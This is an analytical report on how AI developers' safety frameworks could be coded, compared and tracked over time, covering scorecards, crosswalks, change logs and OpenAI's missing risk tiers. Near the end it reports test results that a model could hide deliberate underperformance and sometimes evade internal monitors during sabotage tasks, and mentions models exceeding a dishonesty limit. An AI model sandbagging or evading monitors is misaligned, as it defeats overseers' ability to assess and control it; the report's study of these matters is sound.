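Stable codes, as used for software licences, would also work well for safety commitments. For example, the invented code `OPENAI-PF-2-CYBER-HIGH-3` could stand for the third response to High cyber capability in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI reworded the clause, the new text would get a new code and the old code would still refer to the old text. Anyone judging the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could then cite the wording in force at the time.

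Deprecated codes would help readers interpret older documents. OpenAI once rated its o1-preview model "medium" for biological risk, but its current framework sets only High and Critical thresholds. A reader who sees "medium" in an old system card needs to find the definition that applied then.

The rules for combining licence identifiers also work for safety commitments. AND and OR could join the conditions in a trigger, and WITH could link a promise to an exception, such as OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards after a competitor's release.

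The analogy with software licences does not extend to reuse. Thousands of projects can use the MIT License because it is a fixed text that almost none of them wrote. A project that changes a clause can no longer use the licence's SPDX identifier. Each AI developer writes its own commitments and can revise them at will, so a safety framework would fail SPDX's test of stability. Hardly any two developers' commitments would count as the same text under SPDX's matching rules, so a list of whole commitments would need a separate entry for almost every one.

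Shared identifiers would therefore have to stand for something smaller than a commitment. The obvious candidates are definitions, such as those of "novice", "large-scale internal deployment" or the baseline against which a developer measures how much a model helps. A developer could adopt a listed definition or write its own, but it couldn't use a listed definition's identifier for an altered version.

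The plus sign in `EPL-1.0+` lets the recipient use either the original version of the licence or a later one. It would mean something different for safety commitments, because the developer decides when to revise its framework and the public cannot choose to keep the old promise. A code that always pointed to the latest version would hide such revisions, so records should cite a particular version.

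### A crosswalk for biological weapons

A crosswalk is a table that maps one developer's terms to another's, or to a common list. It lets readers compare developers who have not agreed on definitions. Mapping the twelve frameworks to each other would take 66 tables, while mapping each to a common list would take twelve.

The table below uses a common list of five capabilities and the definitions that METR quoted in December 2025. OpenAI's and Magic's texts were still in force in September 2026. Microsoft has revised its framework since METR quoted it, so its column shows the older wording.

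| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help an expert make a known biological weapon | No level | Medium | Below threshold |
| Help someone with basic technical training make a known one | High | High | Threshold met, if it is a viable pandemic agent |
| Help someone with little skill make a known one | High | Critical | Threshold met, if it is a viable pandemic agent |
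| Help an expert make a highly dangerous new one | Critical | Critical | Threshold met |
| Make one with no human involvement | Critical | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The labels "High" and "Critical" match in the second and fourth rows but not in the third. OpenAI's High level is about "novices" with a basic technical background. Despite the name, they are closer to Microsoft's "medium-skilled" actor, such as a person with a STEM education, than to its "low-skilled" actor. Microsoft places the medium-skilled actor under High and mentions the low-skilled actor only under Critical.

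OpenAI's definition does not mention people with less training than that. The table puts them under High because a model that could guide an unskilled person through the work could presumably guide a trained one too. A good crosswalk would mark this as an inference.

The developers also measure against different baselines. OpenAI's is fixed at the tools of 2021, whereas Microsoft's Low level covers answers that contain only information "already publicly available", which becomes easier to satisfy as more information is published. In principle, the same model could move down Microsoft's scale over time while its level on OpenAI's stayed the same.

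Some definitions do not fit the list. In the version METR quotes, Google DeepMind's first level concerns "low to medium resourced actors" and the additional harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. Someone can be poor and highly skilled, so this level does not clearly match any row. The definitions also differ in scope. Microsoft's levels include radiological and nuclear weapons, while Magic's threshold is limited to biology.

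Each cell of a crosswalk should record whether the developer's term matches the common term, is broader or narrower, or only overlaps with it, and which version of the developer's framework it comes from. Someone has to keep the crosswalk up to date, because any revision of a framework could make a cell wrong.

### How custom terms defeat comparison

No shared list will cover everything, so developers will need custom terms. The danger is that they will also use them where a standard term would do. US public companies make the same choice when they file financial statements in XBRL, a format in which each figure has a tag. Most tags come from a standard list, but a company may create its own if nothing on the list fits. Software that compares a figure across companies looks for the same tag, so it leaves out any company that created its own.

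In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Roger Debreceny and colleagues judged about 40% of the custom tags in early filings unnecessary, because the standard list already had an equivalent. Inexperience probably explains some of these tags. But a company with something unflattering to report also has a reason to prefer a tag that nobody else uses, and a tag alone does not show why the company chose it.

License labels have the same problem on a smaller scale. Jewitt and colleagues found 765 license labels in their AI supply chains and could not match 495 of them to any recognized license. Most of these labels were rare, so excluding them removed only 12.2% of the chains. Each exclusion matters more with only twelve safety frameworks, because a single developer's custom term removes a twelfth of the comparison, and that developer may be the one readers care about most.

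Fedora provides an example of how to manage custom terms. A changelog hosted by Oracle (2026) records that Fedora's maintainers deleted a custom license code in February because it duplicated one on the SPDX list. They also replaced an exception's custom code, which had "Temporary" in its name, with a permanent one. Maintainers can make these changes because the text behind each custom code is available to compare.

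A schema for safety commitments could require the same. A developer that used a custom term would have to define it in full, name the nearest listed term and explain the difference. The European Union has a similar rule for financial reports, under which a company must generally link a custom tag to the closest broader tag on the standard list. Software could use the nearest listed term to include the developer in a rougher comparison. A developer could still exaggerate the difference, but others could see the explanation and challenge it.

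### Negotiating a vocabulary at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has been trying since January 2025 to agree on a related vocabulary for publishers who want to tell AI companies, in a form that software can read, how they may use a web page. The working group believed it was nearly finished by June 2025, but it received fundamental objections when it asked for final comments in September.

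IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes a central objection, that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Because search engines use AI throughout, a publisher who refuses "AI" might unintentionally refuse them too. The group's editors proposed naming purposes instead, with terms for producing foundation models (large, general-purpose models), for AI output and for search. In IETF's *AI Preferences*, the slides for a November 2025 meeting, the group's chairs acknowledged that they had not seen how strong the disagreements were, and moved the target date from August 2025 to August 2026.

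By March 2026 participants had criticized "AI output" as well. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that the group had removed many contentious terms and was aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product". *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the September draft (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has just three categories: AI training, AI use and search. A publisher can write `train-ai=y, search=n` to allow training and refuse search, and any category the publisher leaves out counts as unknown. The draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

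The group has therefore also missed its second target date. "AI use" covers material that goes into a generative model, unless the user provides it directly. Participants spent late August and early September arguing about what "directly" means. In early November, they were still sending proposals on open issues to the IETF mailing list, and the chair was polling members about another meeting in February 2027.

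Keller and Thomson are stricter about custom terms than SPDX. Adding a category requires a formal revision of the standard, and software must ignore any label it does not recognize. These rules keep the vocabulary comparable, but a publisher with an unusual condition has no standard way to express it. The SPDX approach seems better for safety commitments, because software that ignores an unfamiliar term could miss an exception.

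The comparison with the IETF suggests that safety terms may be hard to agree on. An SPDX code describes a license that already exists, so few people lose anything when the list gains an entry. The IETF's terms affect what AI companies can do with other people's work, and in some jurisdictions a stated preference may have legal force, so participants have reason to dispute the wording. The designers of P3P, the earlier format for privacy policies, also disputed how large its vocabulary should be. A definition of "novice" is more like the IETF's terms than like a license code, because it could determine whether a company may release a model.

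### Who should maintain the list

The Frontier Model Forum could probably assemble a list fastest, because its members write many of the frameworks. But they would also be defining the thresholds that restrict them, so each would have a reason to favor wording that its own models do not yet meet. The easiest compromise would be a vague term that suits everyone. A regulator could require developers to use its definitions, but California and the EU might well choose different ones.

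An open group on the SPDX model looks like the better choice, with named editors, published criteria and no veto for developers. It should start with definitions that developers already use, including rival ones under separate codes, without trying to settle which is right. For example, OpenAI's novice and G42's beginner in biology could each have an entry. This would avoid much of the IETF's difficulty, but the list would be longer and there would be less agreement. Regulators could later require one of the entries, citing a fixed version so that later edits to the list would not change the law.

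The group would also need paid staff. Volunteers can maintain the SPDX list because licence texts rarely change, but an editor of safety terms would have to reread a framework every time a developer revised it.

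## Comparing developers' commitments

Developers do not yet share a vocabulary, so researchers who want to compare safety frameworks have to impose one. They list criteria, look for the passages in each document that are relevant to each criterion, and score what they find. The resulting table has a row for each developer, like a set of commitment records, except that the developers never have to agree with the entries.

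### Choosing criteria and assigning scores

Criteria for comparing developers can come from their own commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides eight commitments that companies first made to the US government in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. All 16 companies in the study had signed the same commitments, so none could score well just by promising less.

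Each company writes its own safety framework, so scoring companies only on whether they kept their commitments would favor those that promised least. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, therefore uses an outside standard drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR avoids the problem by not scoring the frameworks. It quotes them under common headings and lets readers judge.

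Counting passages is a poor substitute for judging their content. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) used a language model to apply one set of definitions to 49 documents on AI governance. It warns that a count of passages about harm could rank an advisory report above a bill that gives people a remedy. SaferAI addresses this problem by scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". The strength field in a commitment record would capture roughly the same difference.

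### Measuring agreement between coders

Scores depend on who assigns them, so researchers often have two people score the same material separately. Two members of Wang's team scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores.

Raw agreement looks better than it is, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect by chance, then:

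kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table below shows one hypothetical split of the 480 scores that fits the 363 agreements and the final results, in which companies earned about 53% of the available points.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 197 | 59 | 256 |
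| First coder: no | 58 | 166 | 224 |
| Total | 255 | 225 | 480 |

1. The coders agree on 197 + 166 = 363 scores, so p_o = 363/480 = 0.756.
2. The first coder answers yes 53.3% of the time and the second 53.1%. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.533 × 0.531 = 0.283 of cases and both would answer no in 0.467 × 0.469 = 0.219. Adding these gives p_e = 0.502.
3. Kappa is therefore (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51.

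The coders' kappa of 0.51 puts their agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but by the usual rule of thumb it is only moderate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments and on how unevenly companies document what they do.

Kappa can be much lower when one answer is rare. Suppose the coders still agreed on 75.6% of scores, but each answered yes only 15% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 0.745 and kappa would be 0.04. Both coders would answer yes in only about a tenth of the cases where either did. Some criteria for safety frameworks come close to this, because almost every developer scores near zero on them.

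Even a high kappa does not show that the scores are right, since two coders can misread a passage in the same way. The same applies to the high agreement Zhu found between runs of a language model.

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, which it could express as a number of deaths or as a scenario. Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. SaferAI publishes a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, so a developer or a critic can dispute any of them.

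One researcher scored three of the study's four dimensions, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how closely independent readers would agree, because the reviewers started from existing scores.

The four dimensions count equally toward the overall score. These are the results in the latest version of the study:

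| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI is just behind at 33%, and G42 is third at 24%.

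The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. SaferAI computes it by applying the usual weights to the highest score on each criterion. Suppose two companies were rated on two equally weighted criteria, and each scored 50% on a different criterion and zero on the other. Both would average 25%, but the ceiling would be 50%. In the real data, Anthropic's 75% for having an executive responsible for risk counts toward the ceiling, although the median developer scores zero on that criterion.

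SaferAI takes the ceiling of 54% as evidence that developers could do much better by copying each other. This seems right for governance, where a company could appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without new science. But the figure is probably a little too high, because any scoring involves some error, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select the ones that were too generous. The calculation also assumes that a company willing to make one firm promise would be willing to make all the others.

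The lowest scores often reflect things that developers have not specified. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. None scored above 10% on a process for finding kinds of risk not listed in advance. Seven scored zero on internal audit. In a schema with fields for these points, many would be blank or nearly blank.

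These results describe the frameworks of 2025. SaferAI used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May of that year, and Anthropic and five other developers have issued new versions since. The low percentages measure the frameworks against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, which comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

SaferAI acknowledges limits in its method. It rates only the written framework, so a company with good practices scores badly if its document is thin, and a well-written framework scores well even if the company ignores it. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one too high to be useful.

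SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a further complication. SaferAI discloses this, and it does not make the score wrong. But G42 finished ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, perhaps partly because people who knew what a good framework should contain helped write it. If a standard format came with public scores, other developers could hire similar help and raise their scores whether or not their conduct changed.

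### Conduct against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring what companies do. They gave a company a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

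A zero in this study could mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. The difference matters most for model weight security, where eleven companies scored zero, because a company might have good reason to keep its defenses private. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The second cannot be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8%. Readers can find such errors because the scores are laid out as data.

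High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received full marks because they do not make models that produce either. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 83.9%. A commitment record would avoid this problem if "not applicable" were a separate value from "yes".

Vague commitments were also hard to score. The companies had committed to "protecting children", and Wang's team gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team's rule was to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company did. This rule is consistent, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen a stricter one without contradicting the commitment's wording.

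### The AI Safety Index, and why rankings differ

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers far more than commitments. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts gave letter grades based on the evidence, each in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

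Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The table compares the three assessments for every developer that appears in at least two of them.

| Developer | SaferAI: 2025 frameworks | Wang and colleagues: disclosed conduct to 2024 | Index: overall, June 2026 | Index: safety frameworks only |
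|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory | F | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded | Not graded |

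Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in every column, though not always in that order. In Wang's study a single indicator separates them. The percentages are not comparable across columns because one study awards a point for any adequate evidence and the other measures the text against an ideal. Microsoft's 73% for keeping its promises therefore can't be compared directly with its 18% for how it writes them.

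The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, a gap too small to mean much given how much judgment the scores involve. It credits Meta with more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, and marks Google DeepMind down for phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI says such differences arise because other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

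Scope does not fully explain the difference. In its safety frameworks domain, the index uses SaferAI's indicators, yet its reviewers placed Google DeepMind above Meta. They decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, and they considered later evidence, including an update to Google DeepMind's framework that covers manipulation and misalignment. A shared format would help with part of this, since everyone would start from the same dated entries. But reviewers would still have to decide how much a promise to monitor a model should count compared with a promise to keep its weights secure.

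### Standard forms already in use

With a standard form, a company answers the questions itself, whereas in the assessments so far, outsiders interpret the company's text. The best-known example for AI developers is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. It turns the code's 11 actions into structured questions on subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

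The OECD launched the form in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyzes those reports. The OECD released a second version of the form in May 2026 to attract more kinds of organization, especially smaller firms (OECD, 2026). Companies can submit a report at any time, and the OECD publishes it.

The OECD says on the page for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that the reports will make measures for reducing risk easier to compare. A reader can put two companies' answers on incident reporting side by side without searching through two long documents. But the companies answer largely in their own prose, so their answers to the same question can use different definitions and vary in detail.

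In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that the answers are voluntary and unverified, and that the second version does not ask which risks a company faces or which measures address which risk. That omission is a serious gap for comparing safety commitments, because an if-then commitment links a specific danger to a safeguard. Two companies could both report that they test models and restrict access without telling a reader what result would make either of them hold back a release.

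The European Union's Model Documentation Form is more precise but has a different purpose. It is part of the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer uses it to record facts about one model, such as its release date, the kinds of input it accepts, its size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. Some entries are choices from a list, such as a range for the model's size, which makes them easy to compare.

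The form marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the answers but doesn't require it, so most people will probably never see them. The form also has no fields for capability thresholds or for what the developer will do when a model crosses one, because the code deals with severe risks in a separate chapter. A regulator could therefore use the form to compare two models' training but not their developers' safety commitments.

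Saeri and colleagues hope that reporting on AI will develop as climate reporting did. Companies at first reported their emissions in inconsistent formats, a common framework followed in 2017, and governments later made such reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. The precedent is encouraging, but emissions can be measured in tonnes, and neither the OECD's form nor any safety framework has a similar unit for how well a company controls a dangerous model.

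### Language models as readers

Since language models can already do much of the reading, it is reasonable to ask why developers should fill in a form at all.

The objection is mostly right about content that is present but hard to find. The best evidence comes from privacy policies, because researchers have large sets of human labels to test against. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, about 52,600 words in total. One task was to check for disclosures that European law requires. The best combination of model and prompt had an F1 score of 94%, compared with 48% for an older, specialized tool. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a model's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that it finds).

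The models labeled passages well but less completely. Compared with expert labels for ten other policies, their precision averaged 82% on what a company collects and 91% on what it shares with others. Recall was about 71% for both, so the models missed nearly three in ten of the experts' labels. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 0.9 on most of its labeling tasks and notes that human annotators do not fully agree with one another.

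The models were much worse at finding contradictions within a policy. Depending on the model and prompt, only 9% to 26% of the contradictions they reported were real. Of the 18 real ones, 15 turned up under one combination of model and prompt. GPT-5.2's precision rose from 9% to 26% when the prompt defined what counts as a contradiction, and precise criteria also helped on the more detailed legal checks. A shared vocabulary would supply such definitions, so it would be useful even if software did all the reading.

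Comparisons of AI safety documents are harder to test because there is seldom a correct answer to check against. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five language models rate, from 0 to 5, how similar pairs of policy documents were on 15 subjects. On the two pairs that three experts also rated, the models' scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, and the choice of model made more difference than the choice of expert. The documents came mostly from governments, and the models had no detailed scoring guide, which probably explains part of the gap.

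Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these studies, so error rates are probably lower today. The case for a shared format should therefore not rest on software being bad at reading.

A better argument for a shared vocabulary is that developers' documents leave out some of the information needed to compare them. A careful reader can find OpenAI's exception for a competitor's release, though it is easy to miss. But OpenAI does not define "large-scale" internal deployment, so a language model asked whether OpenAI's use of GPT-5.3-Codex was large-scale would have to invent a definition. Most developers also don't state the level of risk they will accept.

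If two careful readers disagree about a developer's commitment and then agree once someone shows them the right page, the content was hard to find. If they still disagree with the same passage in front of them, the developer probably never settled the point. This check works less well with language models alone, because models with similar training may all make the same guess, which would make an open question look settled. Anyone using models should require a quotation for every entry and allow "not specified" as an answer.

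An outsider's reading of a commitment also doesn't bind the developer. OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's reading of its cybersecurity clause, and it could reject one produced by a language model. Rejecting the Midas Project's reading would have been harder if OpenAI had filled in the trigger field itself.

Language models could draft a record for each commitment, people could check the quotations, and developers could correct the draft and add any missing information. This would be much less work for developers than writing every record from scratch. Saeri and colleagues used a similar process in their study of how 200 large companies discuss AI risks. A language model coded passages from 539 documents, and people checked every classification. The team then emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, but only 16 responded.

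Some of the others may have had nothing to correct. The Future of Life Institute got a better response to its survey, which five of the nine developers in its index completed. The four that did not, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the four lowest overall scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores, since the survey was part of the evidence. But the pattern also suggests that a voluntary form would be least complete for the developers the public knows least about.

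## Tracking changes and fulfilment

A comparison of developers is out of date as soon as one of them revises its framework or releases a model. Someone following a promise over time can find changes by comparing two versions of the text, but judging whether the developer kept the promise also requires evidence of its conduct, most of which the developer controls.

### One promise in two versions

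OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Both versions restrict the release of dangerous models. In the table below, a change is "stronger" if it leaves OpenAI less freedom, "weaker" if it leaves more, "reworded" if it leaves about the same, and "moved" if OpenAI now deals with the matter elsewhere.

| Field | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
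|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomous models | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself | Partly moved, and weaker |
| Trigger | The risk left after safeguards is High or Critical | The model's capability is High or Critical | Reworded |
| Required before release | Remaining risk of Medium or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Weaker |
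| Required during development | Remaining risk of High or lower | Safeguards once capability is Critical | Reworded |
| Exceptions | None for competitors' releases | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a competitor's release | Weaker |
| Evidence | A scorecard of risk levels | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Stronger |
| Who decides | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Same | None |

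The condition for release is the hardest to classify. In 2023 OpenAI defined Medium in writing for each danger, so a reader could compare a model with the definition. The 2025 version has no Medium level, and the company decides what is sufficient. But the 2023 score also depended on the company's own judgment, so another reader could reasonably call the change "reworded". The new exception clearly weakens the promise, even though OpenAI attached conditions to it.

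A tracker has to follow commitments that developers move elsewhere. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories in its Preparedness Framework, which have no thresholds, so the condition for release no longer applied to them. It removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered part of that subject as "harmful manipulation", again without thresholds. A tracker that compared only successive versions of the Preparedness Framework would have missed this later addition and recorded only the removal.

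### Weakened commitments

SaferAI reports in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some revisions to these frameworks made commitments less specific or less firm without a clear justification. It argues that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the developer logs its changes and explains them. It also notes that an explicit limit on risk makes any later weakening visible.

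xAI's limit on dishonesty is a good example. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts its early history for the Midas Project. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%, and in June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a qualitative criterion.

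Outsiders could follow all of this because the original promise contained a number. The new criterion might be stricter in practice, but nobody outside xAI can check a test score against it. A field for exceptions would have required xAI to say before the release whether coding models were exempt.

Anthropic weakened a more important promise in February 2026, but it gave reasons. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

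Karnofsky's argument has some merit. If a developer can avoid a burdensome duty by interpreting its own tests generously, the duty protects the public less than it seems to. But the same argument supports keeping the duty and letting someone else interpret the tests. A tracker can mark the change as a weakening and record the company's reasons in a separate field without settling this question.

### What change logs show

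OpenAI promises to log material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. The public may not learn why a change was made until a month after it takes effect. Updates that are not material need no entry, and the company's legal team oversees the process, so there could be disagreement about which changes are material.

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six dated entries for September, most of them with some explanation. In one, OpenAI reports that it corrected its results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. In another, it reports that it removed a chart to reduce confusion. But the HealthBench entry omits both the old and new figures, so a reader who did not save the original card cannot tell from the log how large the error was.

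These logs record only the changes that the developer noticed and chose to describe, so readers need the earlier text to check that nothing is missing. If developers published each version as a set of commitment records, software could list every changed field, and readers would need the developer's log mainly for the reasons behind the changes.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defines risk tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these risks.

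In September 2026 the Midas Project examined the three major models OpenAI had released since publishing this framework. Forlini reports that the group found no tiers for any of them.

| Danger | GPT-5.6 preview (June) | GPT-5.6 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No tier published | No tier published | No tier published |
| CBRN threats | No tier published | No tier published | No tier published |
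| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | No tiers defined | No tiers defined |
| Loss of control | No tier published | No tier published | No tier published |

The gaps were easy to find because a tier is a named value that should appear once for each danger, so anyone could look for it in a system card. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, readers first had to agree on what OpenAI's sentence meant.

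It is harder to say whether the blanks are breaches. Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to a tier for every new model in all four categories, but OpenAI writes only that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but does not promise to publish the tier itself. The three manipulation cells could not have been filled, and OpenAI could dispute that the other nine blanks are breaches.

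OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied with the law and that it shares its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI did not explain in this reply why the tiers were missing.

For cyberattacks, the omission matters little in practice, because the Preparedness ratings give nearly the same information. Tier 2 closely resembles High, and Tier 3 resembles Critical. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 preview models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, gave the July release the same ratings, and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. A reader could infer Tier 2 for the two earlier releases and Tier 3 for Astra. This inference is less certain for CBRN threats, because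 the Preparedness ratings leave out radiological and nuclear weapons.

Loss of control is the more serious gap. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so readers have no rating to infer a tier from. OpenAI did publish test results showing that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Tier 2 describes a model that does the work of a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. Whether Astra fits that description depends partly on whether evading monitors sometimes is close enough to doing so reliably. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which may be why it did not name one for Astra, but it could have published a provisional tier or written "undetermined".

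### Whether later releases supplied the tiers

OpenAI appears not to have filled the gaps since. It edited the Astra card four times on September 22 and 29, after the Midas Project's complaint, but added no tiers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later cards, including one for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October 30, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, both use the Preparedness Framework's categories.

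*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the GPT-6.2 system card part by part and quotes its ratings. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating is relevant to loss of control because OpenAI lists self-improvement as a possible cause, but the rating isn't a tier. OpenAI may have given tiers to regulators in a separate report, and a tracker that relies on system cards would miss them.

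### Parallel documents

The tiers are missing partly because OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) presented the newer one as applying "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The frameworks' levels differ in definition as well as name. In OpenAI's legal document, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident counts as severe harm, whereas in the Preparedness Framework severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tier 2 for cyberattacks also refers to help for "small organizations", a phrase missing from the definition of High. A model could in principle meet one definition but not the other.

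The legal document is clearer about who owes the duty. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code. A tracker could use those names in the party field, but only for the promises in this document.

Shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic separated its documents so that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover legal requirements and its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice. It also wrote that the law ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments later. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Anthropic did this openly, but the case shows that a company can change significant commitments outside the document it designates for the law.

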